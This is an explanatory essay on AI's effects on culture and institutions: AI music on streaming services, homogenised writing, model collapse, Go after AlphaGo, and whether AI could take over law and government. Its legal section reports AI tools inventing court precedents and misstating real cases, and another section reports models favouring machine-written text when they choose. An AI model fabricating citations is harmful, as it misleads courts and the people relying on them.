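| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

The number of other tracks has changed little, so machine-made music seems to have added to human music rather than replaced it. Some musicians may have switched to AI while new ones took their place, and the "other" tracks include some that people made partly with AI. But these figures give no sign that people have stopped recording songs. Headlines also slightly overstate the 50% figure. The Next Web reports it for the whole of June, but *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer press release from October, gives it only for peak days.

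Fully AI-generated tracks draw between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and most of those streams are fake. In a typical fraud, someone uploads thousands of songs and has bots play them to collect royalties. A man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to earning more than $8 million this way, The Decoder reports. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If 85% were fake, genuine listening would be:

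1% × 0.15 = 0.15% of all streams, up to 3% × 0.15 = 0.45%

The fraud figure is an upper limit, so genuine listening could be higher. An earlier estimate, which Michigan Public reported in August 2025, put the fraudulent share at about 70%. At that rate, genuine listening would be 0.3% to 0.9% of all streams.

Comparing machine-made music's half of new uploads with its less than 1% of all streams is a little unfair, because people mostly play older songs. If, for example, recent uploads of every kind attracted a tenth of all listening, machine-made tracks with 0.45% of all streams would have 4.5% of the listening that goes to recent music, which is still far below half.

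Figures from elsewhere are similar. Barmack (2026) reports in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that a third of new uploads are synthetic but that they account for less than 0.5% of listening. According to Ta Nea, the AI platform Neume analyzed 123,000 AI songs and found that nearly half had never been played, even by their makers, and that 97% had fewer than 50 plays. Plenty of human-made music goes unheard too. The data company Luminate found that about a quarter of all tracks on streaming services had no plays in 2023. Still, Neume's explanation that many users make songs for the fun of making them is plausible.

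### Taste or policy?

Low listening figures may reflect what services choose to promote as well as what people like. Deezer keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so users find one only by searching for it or following a link. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. Since July it has also been deleting AI tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months.

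Other services also restrict AI-generated music. Bandcamp bans music that is wholly or substantially AI-generated, and TIDAL is banning fully AI-generated music, according to *AI-Generated Music* (Grace L., 2026). Spotify announced that from mid-September 2026 it would exclude profiles it classifies as "AI Personas" from its recommendations by default. Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objects that this protects a class of producers instead of serving listeners' taste.

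Geudens has a point about the evidence, whether or not the policy is a good one. A song that no service recommends will find few listeners, so its failure is weak evidence of poor quality. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, people at these companies are deliberately limiting how well machine-made variants spread. A service could measure how much this matters by recommending AI tracks to a random group of willing users as often as it recommends human tracks by equally unknown artists. If the users skipped and saved both kinds at the same rate, policy would explain most of the gap.

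Some machine-made music has found an audience anyway. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) notes that Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, two acts that openly use AI, have appeared on Billboard charts. Monet is an invented singer, but a Mississippi poet, Telisha Jones, writes the words and uses Suno to turn them into songs. Monet's success on the charts therefore doesn't show a machine fully replacing a songwriter.

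Many people also have machine-made songs without realising it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The 57% covers only new customers, and a few of their tracks may have been wrongly flagged as AI-generated. If the detector wrongly flags one human track in 10,000, almost a tenth of people with 1,000 songs would have at least one flagged by mistake.

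A reach of 57% could still mean a tiny share of listening. Someone with one AI song among 500 counts towards the 57%, but if they play all their songs equally often, that song makes up 0.2% of their listening.

### Books and video

There is much less evidence on books, because no large bookseller publishes a count of machine-written titles. In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day, a limit few human authors would reach. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel have since found that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled after language models became widely available, while average use per new book fell. Their figures count all new books, so the link to AI is inferred from the timing.

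Video is the only field where a recommendation system has been observed promoting machine-made work to new users. In 2025 Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new YouTube account and judged 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown, or 21%, to be AI-generated. Among 15,000 of the world's most popular channels, it also found 278 that consisted entirely of low-quality AI video, with about 63 billion views between them. One new account is a small test, and YouTube would adapt the feed once the user had watched a few videos. But the contrast with Deezer suggests that what a service recommends can affect attention more than the number of uploads does.

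### Whether people prefer machine-made work

In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed to tell them apart. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, about 12.5% of people would have passed by tossing a coin for each song. Only 3% passed, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the result. Perhaps the AI songs sounded especially human, or many people chose not to answer. The survey didn't ask which song people liked best, so it doesn't show whether they prefer machine-made music.

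In a 2024 experiment that is now mostly of historical interest, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested whether people could tell poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, from imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. Readers guessed the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When they didn't know who had written the poems, they also rated the imitations higher on most qualities. Porter and Machery thought this was because the imitations were easier to understand, and people who seldom read poetry took the difficulty of the real poems for a fault. The result is better evidence of how casual readers judge poetry than of whether ChatGPT could write as well as Plath.

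Expert readers also sometimes prefer machine writing. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had graduates and students of leading writing programmes compete with language models at writing passages of a few hundred words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. When the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's version for both style and quality. The typical cost was $81 per author. The study did not test whether a model can write a coherent 400-page novel.

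People tend to like a work less when they think a machine made it. In Porter and Machery's study, readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-generated, whoever had written them. Daniel Shank and colleagues found the same for classical music in 2023, but not for electronic music, perhaps because people expect it to sound mechanical.

It is less clear that this dislike changes what people do. The economist Martin Abel and a colleague had GPT-4 write a short story and told half of their readers that a human had written it. Readers who knew that it was machine-made called the story more predictable and less authentic. But when the story broke off halfway, they gave up as much money and time to read the ending as the other readers did.

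Attitudes to AI music have been getting worse. In Luminate surveys reported by Michigan Public, net interest (the share of people comfortable with AI in music minus the share uncomfortable) fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. About a third of people didn't mind either way. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points in a year, and 41% wanted to be able to filter it out. If Abel's readers are typical, these opinions will affect listening less than the percentages suggest, especially when people don't know the music is AI-generated.

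### What creators have lost

The clearest measurements of lost income come from freelance work, where clients want a usable text or picture and may not care who made it. In a 2024 study of the online marketplace Upwork, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than if they had followed the same trend as freelancers less exposed to AI. Freelancers who worked with images lost 3.7% of their jobs and 9.4% of their earnings after the first popular image generators came out. Freelancers with good reputations fared no better. The study covered the effects of models from 2022 and 2023, which are far weaker than today's.

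Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a stock-picture marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images, letting buyers choose between those and human work. Total sales went up, but the number of artists who didn't use AI went down. AI images displaced human work in both supply and buyers' attention, in a market where few customers look for a particular artist.

Surveys report larger losses but are weaker evidence. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, asked its members in early 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, and they can't always know why a client stopped hiring them.

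Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide a pool of money according to each artist's share of total streams, so every play of an AI track slightly reduces what other artists earn. If AI tracks have 0.45% of genuine listening, they take about 45 cents of every $100 in the pool. If a service failed to detect the fraud and paid for all the AI streams, at 3% of the total, they would take $3. Undetected fraud would therefore cost musicians several times more than genuine listening to AI tracks does now. Deezer withholds payment for streams it finds to be fraudulent and describes the overall effect on its artists' royalties as minimal.

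Some artists may lose more than averages suggest. Sony Music has asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 songs that imitate its performers, according to Ta Nea, and a Sony executive says these songs do direct commercial harm. The singer SZA complained to the magazine i-D about AI covers that appear as soon as an artist releases a song.

The most widely quoted figure on musicians' income is a forecast from a 2024 study for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers. Anadolu Agency's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms* reports the study's projections for 2028: AI would account for about 20% of streaming revenue and 60% of music libraries' revenue, and nearly a quarter of music creators' income would be at risk. CISAC's members have an interest in the answer, and income "at risk" may never be lost.

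The forecast for streaming looks hard to reach. AI's share of genuine listening on Deezer would have to grow more than fortyfold from 0.45% in about two years, while streaming services are removing AI music from their recommendations. The forecast for music libraries is more believable. These libraries sell background music for advertisements, films and shops, and their customers are more like Upwork's clients than like fans. Streaming figures wouldn't show composers losing that work.

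## What happens when people and models learn from machine-made text

As machine-written text has spread, web pages have become more alike in what they say. People read those pages, and developers collect them to train new models, so machine-made text can change both how people write and what later models produce. Nearly all of this influence occurs without anyone directing it. Many researchers fear that it will make culture more uniform. Harari, by contrast, fears that AI will imitate human works at first and then make works unlike them.

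### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast" far more often than people do. These words soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but this is weak evidence that people's own vocabulary changed, because they may have pasted in ChatGPT's text. Unscripted speech is a better test because speakers choose their own words.

In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked in podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours. To identify those words, they had OpenAI's models polish thousands of older human texts and compared the word counts before and after. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, after a program trained on human judgments had filtered out those that sounded scripted.

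"Delve" might have become more popular without ChatGPT. To account for this, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They chose the weights so that the mix tracked the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For the period after that, they used the mix to estimate how often people would have said "delve" anyway. If the word would have appeared in 1% of episodes but appeared in 1.44%, ChatGPT's estimated effect is a 44% increase.

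That was the effect in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. It was about 30% in business and education podcasts, 9% in a general sample and slightly negative in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, though the evidence was strong for only 13. When the researchers tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out then, these words showed no such rise.

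The rise of "delve" didn't last. By the last six months of the data, its use had fallen to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. Newer models use it less, and many people now recognise it as a sign of AI writing and may avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed popular.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar pattern with a simpler method. They tracked 20 words associated with AI, and synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate", in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. Use of the AI-associated words rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while use of the synonyms barely changed. However, six of the 20 words became less common, and the researchers leave open whether AI caused the overall rise. The absolute change is also tiny. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses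 per million words, which at 150 words a minute is one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of talk.

The pattern also appears outside English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news articles from 2020–2021 with those from 2023–2024 and found that AI-associated words had become more common in 26 of the languages. But these are written articles, so much of the change could come from journalists using AI.

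Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 people had noticed the pattern. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but a few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people.

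Whether people say "mug" or "cup" matters little. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more important habits of thought might spread in the same way, but their experiment tested only words, and only minutes after the game. The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion suggests that political opinions are much harder to pass on unnoticed.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, let some writers get ideas for a short story from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable than those by unaided writers, and less creative writers benefited most. But the AI-aided stories also resembled one another more. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma because each writer gains from using AI but readers get a narrower range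 of stories.

The loss could be hard to notice at first. Suppose that two stories are unusually alike only if both writers used the same assistant. If a share p of writers use it, the chance that two random writers both used it is p². That is 1% of pairs at 10% adoption, 25% at 50%, and 81% at 90%. Average similarity would barely change while few writers used the assistant, then rise quickly as more did.

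*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that as more people adopted the same AI agent, their works became less varied, although each work was better and took less effort. More back-and-forth between person and machine, combined with more varied agents, helped preserve variety. The paper also cites follow-up research in which people's work stayed more alike after they lost access to AI.

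Experiments that give people one AI suggestion before they write may exaggerate how much variety is lost. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who worked with AI throughout a writing session gradually moved away from its first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost variety.

Variety falls further when AI does all the writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as an essay by GPT-4. In many uses of AI, a person now contributes to a process that AI mostly runs. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) examines whether that person's influence lasts through the AI steps that follow.

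An average measure of similarity also doesn't show whose style changed. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people from India and the United States write about culturally specific subjects with and without AI suggestions. With suggestions, the Indian participants adopted more Western styles, which affected both what they wrote about and how they wrote. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. Suppose a writer in Pune starts a sentence about a festival meal and the program offers roast turkey. Rejecting it takes time, and after enough rejections she may accept whatever is close enough. The study was small, but it shows that when two groups' writing becomes more alike, one group may change more than the other.

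### Different companies, similar answers

If each company's model had its own habits, people who used different chatbots would still produce varied work. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in this way by giving more than 70 of them 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

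When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues don't know why this happens, but suggest that companies may share sources of data or train on one another's output.

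Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will score as similar on this measure because they share a subject. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, which leaves some of the similarity unexplained, but nobody collected human answers for comparison.

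The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, which most models answered with a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 subjects and found that the answers about time were among the least varied. Still, when they asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. Many people would probably say "river" too, and without a human sample it is impossible to know whether 80.5% is unusually high.

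Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, but most users will see only the default answers. Someone who asks a second chatbot for another opinion may get the same one in different words.

### Models that learn from models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a more drastic danger, model collapse. If developers train each new model on the previous model's output, errors build up and the models gradually lose information about the original human data, starting with rare things.

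A bell curve shows how this works. Suppose adults in a country have an average height of 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm and therefore a variance of 100. A researcher measures n adults and fits a bell curve to their heights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. She then draws n imaginary heights from that curve, throws away the real ones, fits a new curve to the imaginary ones, and so on. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true average, so each fit slightly underestimates the spread:

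expected variance after t rounds = 100 × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 100 × 0.99^100, or about 37. A few runs that keep most of their spread raise this average. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 13, a standard deviation of less than 4 cm. If the average height stayed at 170 cm, the model would almost never produce a height above 190 cm, although one adult in 44 was that tall at the start. The average also drifts, typically by about 8 cm, so the final curve is usually both too narrow and centered on the wrong height.

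The effect depends heavily on n. With a million heights in each round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of the variance. Training sets for language models are much larger, but they may contain only a few copies of a rare item. If a regional folk tale appears three times on average in each new training set, there is about a 5% chance (e^−3) that the next set will miss it entirely. A later model trained only on that set can't recover the tale. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error, and the bell curve illustrates only the first, the chance of an unrepresentative sample. A real model may also be unable to represent the true pattern, and training may fail to find the best version of the model.

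The researcher could prevent most of the loss by not throwing anything away. Suppose she keeps the 100 real heights, adds 100 imaginary ones each round, and fits every new curve to the whole pile. By round k, the newest batch is only 1/k of the pile, and the expected loss in that round shrinks to a fraction 1/(n·k²). The total loss is then roughly:

(1/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64/n

With n = 100, the expected variance never falls below about 98, however many rounds she runs. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found more generally that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse.

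*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even when collapse is avoided, a dataset with too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than the real data alone. Some of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, whereas others use the term for models that become useless.

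Companies now deliberately train models on synthetic text, but they can choose which text to use. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates many candidate questions, picks those that target the current model's weaknesses, and has a strong system provide verified answers. It then retrains the original base model on all the verified data so far, so that one model's errors don't pass directly to the next. This works well for arithmetic or computer programs, where a checker can reject wrong answers, but there is no such checker for stories.

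Text collected from the web is harder to control. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the usual remedies assume a developer who controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data or has labels for it. None of these conditions holds for unlabelled web pages. Developers can keep archives from before 2022, but those contain no later events, slang or songs. Yakura and colleagues add that new human text is no longer fully independent of models, because people have started to pick up patterns from the models' output.

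Complete collapse therefore seems unlikely as long as developers keep old human data and check new data. A slow loss of rare words, styles and stories is more plausible. The great improvement in models since 2022 doesn't rule this out, because most tests measure whether answers are correct and would not detect the loss of a folk tale.

### When models do the choosing

Variety also depends on which texts get chosen. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour machine-written text. The study used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each described once by a person and once by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human version and a machine version, seeing each pair in both orders.

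The models chose machine-written product descriptions about 78% of the time, and machine-written paper abstracts and film summaries a little over 60% of the time. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions in only 36% of cases, while the models chose them in 77% to 95%. The order of the two texts also had a large effect, and one model picked the second film summary nine times out of ten. Because every pair appeared in both orders, choosing by position pushes the results towards 50% and probably hides some of the models' preference for machine-written text.

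The models don't seem to favour their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) questions whether the models were responding to AI authorship, since they weren't told who wrote each text. Żatuchin cites evidence that models used as judges score predictable text higher, whoever wrote it. If that is the cause, people who write conventional prose might do well, and those with an unusual style would lose out most.

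Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked on this study, and it offers a first measurement of something his theory lacked, the gap between what people and machines select. If models make a share m of all purchases and people make the rest, the machine-written description wins this share of the time:

(1 − m) × 36% + m × 77%

This passes 50% when models make about a third of purchases, or about a quarter with 95% in place of the 77%. But the models in the study are old, and real buyers also look at prices and reviews.

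The preference would matter most where AI agents shop for people, screen job applications or select papers for a conference. Anyone who wrote without AI would be at a disadvantage, including people who can't afford a good model. Applicants would have a reason to run their writing through a model, which would make applications more alike. Developers who use models to select training data might also favour machine-made text without meaning to. The preference would matter much less where people make the final choice or where a lower price determines it.

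### Go players after AlphaGo

Harari also predicts that AI will create something new. The longest record of such an effect comes from Go, where professionals began to play better and try new moves after AlphaGo and its successors appeared. The players may just have memorised these programs' best moves, a possibility that Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested in several ways in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*.

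The researchers analysed 5.8 million human moves. About 40% matched the program's first choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Players also made better moves after the 20th move of a game, by which point 99% of games had left every known sequence. They had become better at inventing moves as well as copying them. Before superhuman AI, a new move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one on the researchers' quality scale, but afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse.

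There is also good evidence that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with Korean Go players who had no access to the new programs while in the army. They didn't improve significantly, but players with access did.

Over a longer period, the change looks smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The variety of openings rose moderately after AlphaGo. The mix changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared. Japanese players had transformed the opening far more in the early 1930s. The two studies are compatible, because Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves, while Shin and colleagues found new variations further into the game.

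Beheim's results also suggest that machine culture need not be alien. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, yet programs of its kind settled on many openings that people already used. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) rightly calls AlphaGo's famous 37th move creative, but the machines rediscovered much more of human Go than they overturned.

Go players have also come to play more like the machines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match a program's choice. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now replicate AI moves instead of developing their own style. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, told the newspaper Seoul Shinmun in July 2026 that everyone's play is getting closer to AI's. He said that most leading players have memorised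 AI's best moves, and that the winners are those who understand these moves well enough to make them their own.

Earlier that month, Shin Jin-seo had won a three-game match against the program KataGo with a two-stone head start. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he began the second game by following a standard AI-era sequence for more than 50 moves without an error. In the middle of the game, he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two, although the program calculated that fighting meant a lower chance of winning. The attack secured his advantage.

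### Whether machines add anything new

Harari was right that AI can produce ideas no person has had, and mathematics is stronger evidence of this than Go. In 2026 AI systems solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and proof-checking programs confirmed some of the results line by line. A program that could only blend existing texts would not have found these proofs.

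A new idea has to reach people before it becomes part of human culture. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* distinguishes knowledge that people and machines share from knowledge found only in machines, and looks for ways to teach people the latter. If a computer has checked a proof but no mathematician understands it, the proof is correct but gives students and researchers little to build on.

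There is evidence for both sameness and novelty, and which one results seems to depend on how people and machines select ideas. In Go and mathematics, a strange idea survives if it wins games or passes a proof checker. Most stories, slogans and emails face no such test, so when a model offers something likely and the user finds it good enough, less likely ideas never get tried. Nobody has yet shown that AI can start a lasting new style in an art judged only by taste, though that may be partly because these models are so recent.

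The number of separate communities may affect cultural variety as much as the machines' abilities do. Beheim found that the variety of Go openings reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. Many small groups of players had gradually merged into a few large ones, where everyone soon learned the same best moves. Hundreds of millions of people who consult the same few chatbots could form a similar community, even if each works alone.

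## Whether AI could take over law, money and religion from within

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari argued that AI already puts words in order better than many people do, and that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". He applied this to the legal system, books, and religions based on books. But he paid little attention to whether people have to accept the words first. A sentence in a contract or a court order has no effect until the right people adopt it, whereas a strange move in Go can win a game whoever thought of it.

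Harari's argument has two stated premises, that these institutions consist of words and that AI will handle words better than people. The conclusion also needs a third, that whoever handles an institution's words best ends up running it. Harari doesn't defend this, and it has many counterexamples. Speechwriters write better than most presidents but don't run the government. Law clerks draft many American judgments, but the judge can rewrite or reject a draft, and it has no force until the court issues it.

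### Words need authority

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s that people use some sentences to perform actions rather than to describe things, and that these sentences work only in the right circumstances. Saying "I now pronounce you married" marries a couple if the speaker has the legal power to do so, but an actor who says it on stage does not marry anyone. Similarly, a contract needs parties who can hold rights and owe duties, and a judgment needs a court. Even if an AI writes a flawless eviction order, a landlord can't use it to evict anyone until a judge issues it.

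Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who interviewed Harari in Davos, similarly objected that people still watch the Olympics although machines are faster than runners, so they may go on valuing human authors too. Harari replied by asking which financial adviser she would follow, a human with a life story or an AI without one that gives better advice. His reply is persuasive for investments, where people can judge advice by its results, but less so for a verdict or a sermon, where people care who is speaking and on what authority.

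### Signing what nobody reads

Harari's argument is stronger if it doesn't require AI to hold any office. People could keep all their titles and still sign texts that they no longer read or understand. His example of cows, whose lives depend on bond prices, illustrates this, and in Davos he used horses, which can see themselves traded for shiny coins but can't understand money. According to The Sociable, he had already made the same point to central bankers in May 2024, when he guessed that 1% of people really understand finance and asked what would happen if that fell to zero.

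The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described the general problem in 1997. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A manager who knows less than a subordinate often approves whatever the subordinate proposes. As a simplified illustration, suppose an official examines a share E of the drafts on her desk closely enough to change them and signs the rest unread. Then:

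share of texts that the drafter effectively decides = 1 − E

If an official examines 60 of the 100 drafts her office produces each year, the drafter decides the other 40%. If a machine lets the office produce 1,000 drafts a year and she still examines 60, the drafter decides 94%, although her legal powers have not changed.

She loses little if the drafts say what she would have written anyway. But if 2% of them contain something she would have rejected, the number of such texts she signs each year rises from about one (40 × 2% = 0.8) to about 19 (940 × 2% = 18.8).

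The comparison with animals leaves out people's power to refuse. Unlike animals, a government can close the stock exchange. However, refusing is harder when nobody knows what to do instead, so a president whose advisers don't understand a crash may have little choice but to follow the AI's advice.

### Judges and invented precedents

American judges had delegated little drafting or decision-making to AI by the end of 2025. Researchers contacted 502 randomly selected federal judges that December, and 112 replied. According to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 61.6% used AI in their work, mainly for legal research, but only 5.4% used it daily. About two judges (1.8%) used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and the same share used it to "make decisions". Judges who rely heavily on AI may have been reluctant to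 say so. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and one of the researchers, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case himself.

Several judges in the survey weren't sure how their own staff used AI. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later explained that an intern and a law clerk had used chatbots. The rulings were real court orders until the judges withdrew them. They are small examples of what Harari fears, because machine-written text that nobody had checked properly carried a judge's authority.

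Invented precedents are far more common in documents that people submit to courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It includes an Indian case in which a judge relied on four nonexistent precedents. The database held about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Ott (2026), in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, put the total at more than 2,000 by late October 2026. About 60% of the American cases involved people without a lawyer, according to an analysis in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

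Courts can punish false citations severely. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself, and he filed more false citations after the court challenged him. The judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

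These cases mostly count against a takeover, because AI produced plausible legal language and the courts refused to give it any force. But the database includes only the fabrications that someone caught. Checking also takes up judges' time, and some errors are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. In the analysis that Legal Reader describes, 26% of the errors were misrepresentations of real cases. Specialised research tools also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

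### Governments that let AI draft the rules

Some governments want to go further than the courts in using AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write its regulations on matters such as aircraft and gas pipelines. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take Gemini no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee concluded that the staff's job would be to proofread. The sample document Gemini produced appeared to lack the text of the regulation.

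The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. It was therefore planning to have fewer people examine more drafts, which is how the official in the example above lost her real authority.

Before a draft becomes a regulation, American agencies generally have to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court can review. AI is entering those steps too. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies are developing AI tools to sort public comments. Suppose Gemini drafts a rule on truck brakes, a trade association has a chatbot write 5,000 comments, and a second program condenses them into a page of themes for the official who signs the rule. The process would meet every legal requirement even though hardly anyone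 had read the draft or the comments. No known rule has gone through this whole sequence. The one concrete case in ProPublica's report is an aviation rule that the department had drafted with AI but not yet published.

The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft new laws and review existing ones, according to The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules*. The country's white paper on the subject is more cautious. It provides for human oversight and puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

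In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as the cabinet minister who would oversee public contracts and make them "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports. However, the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it. Almost a year later, the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors had meanwhile accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging other tenders. Diella is poor evidence that AI has gained power in government, since the people around it still controlled the contracts.

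How much authority officials lose when AI drafts their documents depends on what they still notice, so counting those documents won't measure the loss. Airports test security staff by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. A ministry could similarly plant errors in drafts and record how many its reviewers catch before signing. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors in human drafts but only 40% in machine drafts, they would be giving up real authority without any change in the law.

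### Markets and payments

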